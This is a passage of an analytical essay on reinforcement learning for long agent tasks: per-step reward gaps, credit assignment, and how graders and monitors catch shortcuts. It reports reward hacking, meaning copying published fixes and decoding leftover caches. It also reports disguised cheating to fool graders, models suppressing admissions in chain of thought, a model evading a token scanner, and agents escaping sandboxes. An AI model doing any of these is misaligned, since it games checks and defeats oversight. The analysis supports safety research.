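| 1,000 | 36.8% | 30.1% | 0.067 | 0.02 | 0.060 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The gap between the two agents' success rates at first grows almost in proportion to task length. At 200 steps, roughly the length of KwaiKAT's agent tasks, it would be 0.032. It peaks near 900 steps and then shrinks as both agents come to fail nearly every time. The ratio between their success rates keeps growing, from 1.2 at 1,000 steps to 2.7 at 5,000, but successes become too rare to reinforce often. At 5,000 steps, even with the more careful agent, about nine in ten groups of 16 attempts would contain no success.

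Longer tasks can magnify a small difference only up to a point. The largest gap depends on the ratio of the two error rates and is about a third of the relative difference between them. Here the error rates differ by 20 per cent and the gap peaks at 0.067. If they differed by 2 per cent, the gap would be at most about 0.007 at any task length.

The one-off gap stays at 0.02 only if the grader rewards the final touch even when the rest of the work is flawed. If the final touch counts only in episodes that would otherwise succeed, the gap falls with the success rate, to about 0.0001 at 5,000 steps.

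The opportunity gap grows fastest. Going from 10 steps to 100 increases it almost a hundredfold, because the agent is more likely both to find a shortcut and to need one in a longer episode. At 5,000 steps, honest work almost always fails, so finding a shortcut is worth nearly the whole reward. Developers who discard tasks that the model almost never solves would avoid this extreme, unless the shortcut makes those tasks look solvable.

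### The general statement

A result that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, the performance difference lemma, covers all three cases. For two policies (ways of choosing actions) π and π′, it gives the difference in average reward J as a sum over steps:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^{\pi}(s_t, u_t)\right]$$

Here s_t is the situation at step t and u_t is the action taken. The advantage of a single step, A^π(s, u), is how much the expected final reward changes if the agent takes action u in situation s and then follows π, rather than following π from s onward. The average is over episodes that π′ generates.

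If π is the agent with the 0.12 per cent error rate and π′ the one with 0.10 per cent, step t contributes

$$0.0002 \times 0.999^{\,t-1} \times 0.9988^{\,H-t}$$

The first factor is the difference in error rates, the second is the chance that the agent reaches step t without a fatal mistake, and the third is the chance that the rest of the episode would succeed. In a 10-step episode both chances are close to 1, so each step adds nearly 0.0002 to the gap. The average step adds about a third as much in a 1,000-step episode, and less than half a per cent as much in a 5,000-step episode. A one-off gap comes entirely from one step. Steps contribute to an opportunity gap only in episodes with a find.

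The lemma holds even if mistakes aren't independent, but the average must be over the situations that π′ reaches. A habit that looks slightly better at every step of π's episodes could therefore reduce total reward if it led the agent into situations that π rarely reaches and the agent did worse there.

### Longer episodes on a fixed budget

Longer episodes also mean fewer of them, since a training run with a budget of M steps has enough for M/H episodes of H steps each. Let ε be the usual rate of fatal mistakes per step, δ the small amount by which some behaviour reduces that rate, and x = Hε the expected number of fatal mistakes per episode. The success rate is then about e^(−x), and the reward gap from the behaviour is about Hδe^(−x). The pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation σ of √(e^(−x)(1−e^(−x))).

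As with the drift threshold in the two-behaviour model, training can act on the gap when Δ√N/σ is large enough. With N = M/H,

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma} = \frac{H\delta e^{-x}\sqrt{M/H}}{\sqrt{e^{-x}(1-e^{-x})}} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{M}{\varepsilon}}\;\sqrt{\frac{x}{e^{x}-1}}$$

This is the signal-to-noise ratio, apart from a factor for how common the behaviour is, which doesn't depend on H. Only the last square root depends on length. It is almost 1 while x is small, and falls to 0.76 at x = 1 and 0.18 at x = 5. Longer episodes therefore don't make a per-step gap easier to detect in training, but running more steps in total does. Four times as many steps doubles the ratio.

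When mistakes are rare, comparing two error rates depends on the number of failures. A million steps at ε = 0.001 contain about a thousand fatal mistakes, whether they form 100,000 episodes of ten steps or 10,000 of a hundred. In very long episodes, though, many steps come after a fatal mistake and can't affect the result. For the two agents above, if the more careful behaviour appears in 1 per cent of episodes, the push matches the typical drift after about 3 million steps, which could be 300,000 episodes of ten steps or 30,000 of a hundred.

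Dividing advantages by the spread of rewards in each group shifts this balance towards short episodes. With groups of 16, the division multiplies a gap by 3.7 at a pass rate of 99 per cent, roughly the rate at 10 steps, but by only 2.8 at 90 per cent, roughly the rate at 100 steps.

A one-off gap is harder to find when longer episodes mean fewer of them. Xiaomi's run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro had a seventh as many episodes as DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero, but about two to five times as many tokens. If steps are proportional to tokens and everything else is equal, Xiaomi's run was 1.3 to 2.1 times as sensitive as DeepSeek's to a per-step gap, but about 2.7 times less sensitive to a one-off gap.

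The derivation also assumes that the behaviour lasts for the whole episode. If the model instead chooses at each step whether to reread its edit, the episode's single reward reinforces or discourages all of these choices together, although at most one of them decided the outcome. This lowers the signal-to-noise ratio for each choice by a factor of √H, or about 32 in a 1,000-step episode. Long episodes with only a final reward therefore favour dispositions that last throughout over equally useful choices that vary from step to step. These dispositions could include thinking about the grader.

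### At most one bit per episode

Ord reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long episodes in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. His argument rests on the limit mentioned earlier, of one bit for each pass-or-fail result. If the success rate is q, the average information is

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Ord derives his pretraining figure of 3 bits per token by starting with GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Picking one of them takes about 16 bits. That falls to about 11 after accounting for how common each token is, and to about 3 after also accounting for the context. As a rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights by its number of training tokens and again gets about 3 bits.

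RL falls further behind pretraining as tasks lengthen. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model trained on month-long projects would learn only one bit from each. Ord guesses that RL will keep producing deep skill in the areas developers train on, but less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with larger pretraining runs.

Information per step and sensitivity to a gap are different quantities, though. The table uses ε = 0.001.

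| Steps per episode | Success rate | Most information per 1,000 steps | Signal-to-noise ratio, relative to very short episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 8.1 bits | 1.00 |
| 100 | 90% | 4.5 bits | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.95 bits | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.01 bits | 0.18 |

Between 10 and 1,000 steps, the information falls to about an eighth, but the signal-to-noise ratio falls by only a quarter. Most of the lost information is about where in the run each failure happened, which matters for learning which step was wrong but much less for learning which of two lasting habits fails more often.

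Reinforcing one habit also takes very little information. Picking out a behaviour that appears once in a thousand episodes requires about ten bits. The 752,640 episodes in Xiaomi's run could supply at most one bit each, or 94 kilobytes in total, which is enough for a few habits though very little for a body of knowledge. Ord's ceiling therefore limits how much a model can learn from RL, but it gives little reason to think that a reward gap will have no effect.

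*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) also finds a ceiling of one bit per pass-or-fail episode but draws a more favourable conclusion about RL. A demonstration in supervised fine-tuning contains more information, but nothing in it marks which parts matter for success. In RL, the features of an episode that affect the reward correlate with it and, on average, the others don't, which separates the useful signal from the noise. With a limited number of episodes, however, some irrelevant features correlate with the reward by chance, and longer episodes contain more of these features.

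*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that learning from final results is not inherently harder than learning from feedback on each step, contrary to the common view. It proves that an algorithm can convert a set of episodes with only total rewards into one with a reward for each step, with an added error that depends on how well the data cover the situations and actions that matter. Coverage then becomes the main difficulty, and it may get worse in long tasks because they can branch in many more ways. Coverage is also poor for any behaviour the model seldom tries.

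Developers can also provide more feedback than a single score. Ord notes that a 32-bit number for partial success would raise the ceiling to 32 bits, though he doubts a model could use more than a few of them. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* lists sparse rewards and coarse credit assignment among the main problems of long agent tasks. KwaiKAT's remedy includes a critic, a second network that estimates during training how an episode is likely to end. If the estimate drops after an edit, the software can lower that edit's advantage without needing more failed episodes to identify it. This would make small per-step differences easier to detect during training, including any that come from a habit the developers don't want.

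Low information per token can explain why RL gains flatten as compute grows only if the handicap it creates grows during training, as it does when episodes get longer. With a constant handicap of 10,000, every gain would take 10,000 times as much compute, but the slope of a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis wouldn't change.

### Do mistakes come independently?

The success rates above assume that a mistake is equally likely at every step, whatever happened before. On this assumption, an agent with step accuracy p has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln 0.5/ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. They then test whether accuracy stays constant.

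The task required no planning. The prompt gave a number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the software named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without thinking first. All but the smallest models got nearly every first sum right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the episode went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its own previous total, whether or not that total was right.

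To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the long context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Context length had almost no effect on the accuracy of models with over 200 billion weights, but these models still made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

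Qwen3 models that could think before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that RL had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue the text plausibly. Another is that the software removed their earlier thinking from the context. The second explanation has some support, because shortening the visible history also helped models that didn't think.

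Most models that now go through long RL runs think before they act, so the independence assumption may suit them better than it suited the older models. But in the adding task a wrong total does not make the next addition harder, whereas a coding agent that damages a file then has to work with the damaged file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. It also cautions that hard tasks cause more failures both before and after any given point, which could explain part of such differences.

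Other evidence suggests that models complete long tasks more often than they would if each step failed independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks that used simulated online services. The models passed 74.4 per cent of the 20-part chains, compared with the 41.4 per cent expected if subtasks had failed independently at the rates measured when each was tested alone. Part of the difference arises because the test of a full chain skips some of the intermediate checks. The rest is probably because a model that can handle the early parts of a chain can usually handle the later ones too.

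A similar pattern appears in METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, had proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of succeeding at a task of length H is

$$\exp\left(-(\lambda H)^k\right)$$

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and declines as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for humans, whose value was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result, withdrew his earlier hypothesis, and put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6.

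The failure rate in this data could appear to decline even if agents don't become more reliable during an episode. If each task had its own constant failure rate, agents would tend to fail the hard tasks early, and the combined rate would fall because mostly easy tasks would remain. Hamilton warns that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data, and METR's own curve fits about equally well. So the decline is compatible with models doing worse after their own mistakes.

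### How dependence changes the gap

Suppose the failure rate declines with k = 0.6, one agent's rate is 20 per cent higher than the other's at every step, and the better agent still has a 50 per cent chance of completing 693 steps. The per-step gap then changes as follows.

| Steps | Gap with a constant failure rate | Gap with a declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
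| 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.038 |

Hamilton's curve uses human time rather than an agent's steps, so these numbers are only an illustration. The largest gap is the same in both cases, but when the failure rate declines, the gap grows more slowly as episodes get longer and persists to much greater lengths. With that decline and a fixed budget, making episodes ten times longer would lower the signal-to-noise ratio by more than a third, even while failures are rare. If the failure rate rose during the episode instead, longer episodes would at first make the gap easier to find.

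The possibility of recovery changes the calculation too. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which an agent makes a mistake with probability 0.03 per step when all is well. After a mistake, each step has a probability b = 0.05 of turning it into a final failure and a probability r of correcting it. With r = 0, about 10 per cent of runs avoid final failure for 100 steps. With r = 0.25, about 60 per cent do. The rate of fatal mistakes is then roughly

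$$0.03 \times \frac{b}{b+r}$$

or 0.005 per step. Raising r to 0.30 would lower it by about 14 per cent. A habit of noticing mistakes therefore creates a per-step gap just as a habit of avoiding them does.

Agents seem to rarely recover from their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes in failed software and computer-use episodes, and found that agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake. In about 43 per cent of failed runs, however, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

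Failures can also cluster at a single step. In *APIFlow-Bench*, 219 of the 855 runs on 20-part chains failed, excluding two families of chains with doubtful grading. In 169 of them, the agent did all the work correctly but submitted a final answer that the checking software rejected, for example because a field was missing. Perfect answers at that last step would have raised the average pass rate by 0.2, a one-off gap three times the largest per-step gap in the tables. All but two of the 169 failures came from two of the nine sets of tasks. Consistently matching the answer to what the checker accepts would have raised the pass rate by 0.8 to 0.95 on those two sets and by almost nothing on the other seven.

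## Unchecked intermediate steps in long tasks

A grader that runs tests at the end of an episode examines only the finished files, so the hundreds of earlier steps affect the score only through those files. An agent can therefore take steps that its developers would never have approved and still earn full reward. Longer episodes give it more chances to take such steps, and training reinforces them along with the useful ones.

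### One copied fix in 200 steps

Suppose an agent's task is to repair a bug in an old version of an open-source library, and that honest attempts succeed about 20 per cent of the time. In one attempt, the agent spends 39 steps reading the bug report and the code. At step 40 it downloads a newer release, in which the maintainers have already fixed the bug, and copies their fix. It spends the remaining 160 steps fitting the copied code into the old version and running the tests, which all pass.

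If 3 of the other 15 attempts in the group pass honestly, the group's average reward is 0.25 and the copying attempt has an advantage of +0.75. GRPO normally gives this advantage to every token the model wrote in the episode, so the tokens for the download at step 40 get the same advantage as those for the careful reading before it and the testing after it.

Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a result. When training has only a final score, it can do this only by averaging over many episodes. The reading steps occur in all 16 attempts, so their average advantage is zero. Copying has an advantage of +0.75, while the honest attempts average −0.05. Over many groups, copying therefore becomes more common, while the reading steps stay about as common as before.

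Averaging doesn't remove careless steps that make no difference to the tests. Suppose that in some attempts the agent deletes a folder nobody asked it to touch. If a quarter of these attempts pass, with an advantage of +0.75, and the rest fail, with −0.25, the deletion's average advantage is zero. Training then has no systematic effect on the habit, which can become more or less common by chance. If deleting the folder also shortens the episode, a length penalty will favour it.

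### Copied fixes in real training runs

Xiaomi found this kind of copying while training its models and calls it solution leakage. *MiMo-V2.6* describes five cases. When asked to repair pytest, a testing tool for Python, the model installed a later version and read its source code. For the astronomy library Astropy, it downloaded a single file from GitHub, and for the plotting library Matplotlib, it copied the whole current project. For Django, a web framework, it read the change history of the original bug report. For the documentation tool Sphinx, it listed the available versions to find a newer one for comparison.

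The model discussed this openly in its reasoning. On the Sphinx task it wrote, "The issue is likely fixed in later versions." None of the five excerpts in *MiMo-V2.6* mentions tests or reward, though each is only a line or two long. A human developer who just wanted the bug gone might well take the same shortcut, but it counts as cheating here because the agent was supposed to work out the repair from the code it had. A final reward can therefore strengthen this shortcut even in a model that never reasons about the grader.

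Cursor found more elaborate cases while training Composer 2.5. In some of its synthetic tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that it passes the original tests. In one episode the model found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool, worked out its file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode (the machine-readable form of a Java program) to reconstruct an interface. Cursor says the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model became more capable. The chance of finding a shortcut at any one step can therefore rise during training, which would widen the opportunity gap even if episodes stayed the same length.

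### How much there is to read

One training step of MiMo-V2.6-Pro contains roughly 3 billion tokens. At 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person would need

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{9} \times 0.75}{250 \times 60} = 150{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

to read it all. That is 75 years of full-time work, and the run had 30 such steps. An average episode would take about six hours. Reviewers could skip much of the tool output, but even a tenfold saving would leave 15,000 hours per training step.

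Reviewers can therefore read only a sample of the episodes. Suppose they read 100 of the roughly 25,000 episodes in each step, and the model copies a fix in one episode in a thousand. Each step then contains about 25 copied fixes, but the sample has only a 10 per cent chance of including one. Over the whole run, the reviewers would read 3,000 episodes in about 18,000 hours and have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one copied fix, but training would already have rewarded nearly all the copying episodes.

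### What automatic checks cover

Developers can narrow what counts as success without checking the intermediate steps of an episode. In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, the agent must write an input that triggers a particular bug in a program. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the grader accepts only crashes of the right type in the right place. This makes it harder to pass with the wrong result but places no limit on how the agent finds the input.

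For tasks that resemble office work, Xiaomi grades with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no items. Software checks facts such as database values, and a language model judges more open-ended items. Some items check that the agent hasn't changed unrelated files or databases, which could catch the deleted folder. A rubric that covers only the end state would miss the copied fix, because a copied patch can look identical to one the agent wrote itself. On some coding tasks, Xiaomi therefore also scores how the agent worked, including whether it gathered evidence and checked the effects of its changes.

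Other checks use a model to read the whole episode. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that some passing attempts rely on hard-coded answers or tampering with the tests, while some failed attempts contain good work. The team first applies rules to remove exploitative attempts, then scores the rest on exploration, verification, recovery from mistakes, honesty and other qualities. It gives less weight to successes that rely on shortcuts, or removes them. The team uses this process mainly to choose training examples, so the model could learn to imitate any shortcut the process misses.

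A per-step value estimate, like the one from KwaiKAT's critic network, can help to locate a damaging edit, but it estimates expected reward, which the copied fix does increase. If the estimate is 0.2 before step 40 and 1 after it, in the simplest version of the method step 40 gets an advantage of about +0.8 and the steps around it get almost none. More accurate credit assignment would therefore reinforce the shortcut more efficiently.

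Cursor's text feedback can counteract a single bad step. Cursor points out that one failed tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. The software therefore inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's probabilities with the hint. It then moves the probabilities without the hint towards those values, for that turn only. A hint against looking up published fixes could discourage step 40 in the same way. But something first has to identify step 40 as a problem, which is much harder than spotting a "Tool not found" message. Cursor reports using the method for coding style and communication, and it found the reward hacks with separate monitoring agents.

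Xiaomi adjusts the advantage of individual tokens for errors that simple rules can detect, such as malformed tool calls. The faulty tokens get an advantage of zero in a successful episode and a larger penalty than the other tokens in a failed one. If Xiaomi treated step 40 this way, training would stop reinforcing the copying but would hardly ever discourage it, because episodes with copying nearly always succeed.

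| Check | What it covers | Effect on the copied fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The finished program | Full reward |
| Rubric for the end state | Files, databases and documents | Usually full reward |
| Model that reads the episode | Actions and their order | Can cancel the reward if it recognises the copying |
| Per-step value estimate | Expected final reward | Concentrates the credit on step 40 |
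| Text feedback | One chosen turn | Can discourage step 40 once something has found it |
| Token penalties | Errors that simple rules can detect | None at present |

### Removing leaks and cancelling rewards

Xiaomi began countering solution leakage before RL. It took cases from early experiments and had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, revise that turn and continue the task properly. It found that including these corrected examples in mid-training improved the model's behaviour.

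Xiaomi also removed leaked solutions from the training environments by deleting build logs, leftover patches and compiled files, cutting off the project history at the version to be repaired, and blocking network access to later releases. A "hack agent" then tried to cheat in the cleaned environments, starting from known tricks and looking for new ones. It found many exploits that Xiaomi had never seen the model use. Xiaomi fixed these and reran the agent until it could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

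This guards only against shortcuts that the hack agent can find. The model in training keeps improving and makes hundreds of thousands of attempts, so Xiaomi also audits episodes offline throughout the run and uses the results to repair environments. The groupwise grader cancels the reward of confirmed hacks. In the example group, the copying attempt's advantage would fall from +0.75 to −0.19. The 39 sound steps before the copying would also receive −0.19, but they occur in the honest attempts too, so on average the penalty does little to discourage them.

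Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent throughout the run for both versions of MiMo-V2.6. That is at most about 15,000 of each version's 752,640 episodes. This excludes undetected hacks. If the grader caught four in five hacks, for example, up to about 3,800 more hacked episodes per version could have kept their reward.

### The second grader's mistakes

A grader that reads the middle of an episode can cancel undeserved rewards, but its own mistakes create new reward gaps. Suppose that copying always passes the tests, that honest work passes 20 per cent of the time, and that the grader catches a share c of the copies. Copying then gets an average reward of 1 − c. At c = 0.7, this is 0.3, so the grader has cut copying's lead over honest work from 0.8 to 0.1. It would have to catch more than 80 per cent of copies for honest work to get the higher average reward. On a task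 that the model solves honestly 90 per cent of the time, catching just over 10 per cent would be enough. The grader therefore has to catch a larger share of copies on harder tasks, where the model also gains more from copying.

The cheats that survive are those the grader tends to miss. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of open copying but only 50 per cent when the agent first writes that it is checking compatibility with a newer release. Open copying then earns 0.1 on average and disguised copying 0.5. The disguise adds 0.4 per episode on such tasks, twenty times the Δ in the rounding example. A model could also learn to score well on a behaviour rubric without cheating on the task itself, for instance by running checks and ignoring their results.

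Xiaomi's audits found fewer workarounds in models trained with groupwise grading, which supports using the second grader. The low rate of confirmed hacks also suggests that open cheating didn't become widespread. But the rate would be just as low if a model had switched to disguised cheating, so it can't show how much cheating remained. An independent audit with a different and more thorough method could check for disguised cheating, provided its results didn't feed back into the reward.

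### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Shortcuts are often easiest to discover in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. But if a grader lowers the reward when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can recover the reward either by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, avoid rewarding hacks, adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit an environment, and clean training data using both agents and manual review.

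Graders that follow these guidelines have to recognise hacks from actions and results alone. They should be able to catch the copied fix, because the download command is visible. Hacks are harder to recognise when an agent writes code that handles only the tested cases, since the same code could come from a deliberate shortcut or a misunderstanding of the task.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that it had accidentally broken this rule by giving some of its graders access to chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of episodes. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of how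 well people can monitor the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

Redwood mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage is unlikely, but argues that an effect too weak to measure in the grader could still matter in a very large run. Graders without access might disagree with one another 3 per cent of the time just because their prompts differ, so the comparison couldn't rule out an effect of 1 per cent. Redwood guesses that the run may have had ten trillion tokens. One per cent of 1.5 per cent of that is 1.5 billion tokens, more than three times the number in Phi-4-reasoning's entire RL stage.

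This assumes that a reward effect 10,000 times weaker needs 10,000 times as many episodes to change the model by the same amount. The average push in the two-behaviour model follows the same rule. But for that push to be distinguishable from random variation, the weaker effect needs 100 million times as many episodes, because the number required grows with the square of the ratio. Redwood says its rule holds for simple policy gradients with small learning rates, where random variation matters less. In a real run, a weak effect spread over all episodes could be less dangerous than the rule implies.

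A penalty on only one kind of statement would be more serious. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and a grader that penalises only those episodes. That would be 15 episodes per million, although the review gives a figure ten times higher. In a run of 100 million episodes, 1,500 such penalties might teach the model to stop mentioning these goals without changing the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's monitorability score might not change either.

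OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the amounts of RL tested weren't enough to change the properties OpenAI examined. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, but notes that rare admissions of bad intentions might change at a different speed. Overall, it thinks OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern, and it estimates a chance of around 3 per cent that the models learned to suppress such admissions.

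Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't fully protect it. Redwood notes that RL on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a model can inherit misleading reasoning by imitating an older model. KwaiKAT's method for rescuing failed attempts gives the model hints until it finds a working patch, then generates a new transcript for the same patch without the hints. The reasoning in the new transcript isn't what led to the patch, so a model that imitates it could also learn to give explanations that don't match how it reached its answer.

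OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) adds evidence that the problem may grow. OpenAI found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and that better pretraining improves what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect proxies, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

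### Monitoring without changing the reward

A monitor can read everything the model writes without teaching the model to hide anything, as long as the monitor's output doesn't affect the reward. The monitor can instead alert people or stop the episode. OpenAI began relying more on this approach after problems with a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a long-horizon model behaved when staff used it internally. In one case, staff had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its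 access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that judging each action separately was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together have an unacceptable result. It paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole episode and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

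After finding that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long episodes, OpenAI also trained them to do this better, which kept them aligned for longer. This is evidence for training on intermediate behaviour directly, though OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say how it rewarded the improvement. These incidents happened during internal use, and OpenAI doesn't say whether rewards in earlier training had encouraged them.

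OpenAI expanded its monitoring of RL in August, after agents in one of its evaluations escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It announced the change in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Small classifiers inspect the network's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The system covers all RL training with tools for OpenAI's more capable models and adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the generation it monitors. The same percentage would have added about $230,000 to the generation cost of Xiaomi's Pro run.

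OpenAI tested the system on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, it caught a real escape to the internet during training within 15 minutes. However, escapes are conspicuous, while a copied fix or a relaxed validation check may look like ordinary work.

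Developers can also make some shortcuts impossible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that, given current safeguards, frontier training should have no live internet access. That would stop the agent from downloading a newer release at step 40, but it would not have stopped Composer 2.5 from using the type-checking cache, which was already inside the environment.

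## How small gaps add up across many kinds of task

A model can copy a bug fix from a newer release or decode a leftover cache only in tasks where one is available. Thinking about what the grader will check could help in almost any task, so training may reinforce this habit in almost every environment, but each trick in only a few.

Suppose a run divides a million episodes equally among 200 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can gain from only 5,000 episodes. If it adds 0.2 to the reward there, it gets the same total push as a general habit that adds 0.001 everywhere, because 5,000 × 0.2 and 1,000,000 × 0.001 both equal 1,000. Training can also act on smaller gaps when a habit is general. By the earlier noise formula, with σ = 0.5 and a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of episodes, the smallest such gap is 0.071 with 5,000 episodes and 0.005 with a million.

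This comparison assumes that reinforcing the habit in one environment makes it more likely by the same amount in all the others. This carry-over, called transfer, is usually partial.

### The "Physics of RL" model

The LessWrong post *Physics of RL* analyses this process mathematically, including when RL produces a model that habitually reasons about reward. A model could also score well by learning what works in each environment. In the extreme case, it would just memorise a table of good actions.

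In one environment, let p be the probability that an episode contains reward-seeking reasoning. The reward-seeking skill s is the average reward of episodes with this reasoning, and the local skill ℓ is the average reward of episodes without it. The expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

The difference s − ℓ is the reward gap. Each of p, s and ℓ is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), of its own hidden variable v, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Training moves the hidden variables in whatever direction raises R. If they are z for p, x for s and y for ℓ, differentiating the definition of R gives

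$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_s\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

The constants α, which the post calls learnabilities, set how fast each skill improves with practice.

The equation for z is the policy-gradient rule from the two-behaviour model, except that the gap now changes during training. If the probability of reward-seeking, p, is 0.01, then 99 per cent of episodes train the local skill, so ℓ may catch up with s before reward-seeking becomes common. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a lead and the local skill improves slowly enough. It can also win without an initial lead if the reward-seeking skill improves very fast.

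With N identical environments trained in parallel, each hidden variable receives the full push from its own environment plus a fraction c of the push from every other, so it moves 1 + (N−1)c times as fast as it would with one environment. The fraction c can differ between the reasoning and the two skills. If reward-seeking reasoning transfers between environments and local skills don't, each added environment speeds up the reasoning but not the skills that compete with it.

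### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the post. Suppose reward-seeking episodes always succeed (s = 1), the local skill starts at 0.5 with α_ℓ = 1, and c is 0.1 for the reasoning and 0 for the local skill. Dividing the equation for z by the one for y and integrating gives

$$F(p) - F(p_0) = K\,\big[F(\ell) - F(\ell_0)\big], \qquad F(u) = \ln\frac{u}{1-u} - \frac{1}{u}$$

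where K = 1 + 0.1(N−1), and p₀ and ℓ₀ are the starting values. Training stops when the model succeeds in 99 per cent of episodes. If reward-seeking starts at 1 per cent, it ends at the following shares.

| Environments | Final share of reward-seeking episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 150 | 7% |
| 200 | 48% |
| 300 | 87% |

The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The table below shows how it depends on the starting share if winning means a final share of at least half. The last column shows the results when the replicator rule, dz/dt = s − ℓ, replaces the first equation and the rest stays unchanged.

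| Starting share | Critical diversity, policy-gradient rule | Critical diversity, replicator rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 1 |
| 1% | 202 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2,054 | 4 |
| 0.01% | About 20,500 | 9 |

Under the policy-gradient rule, a starting share ten times smaller requires about ten times as many environments. This agrees with the post's result, which is a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. The absolute numbers are much less reliable, because the two rules give estimates that differ by a factor of 500 at a starting share of 0.1 per cent, and existing experiments don't show which rule language models follow.

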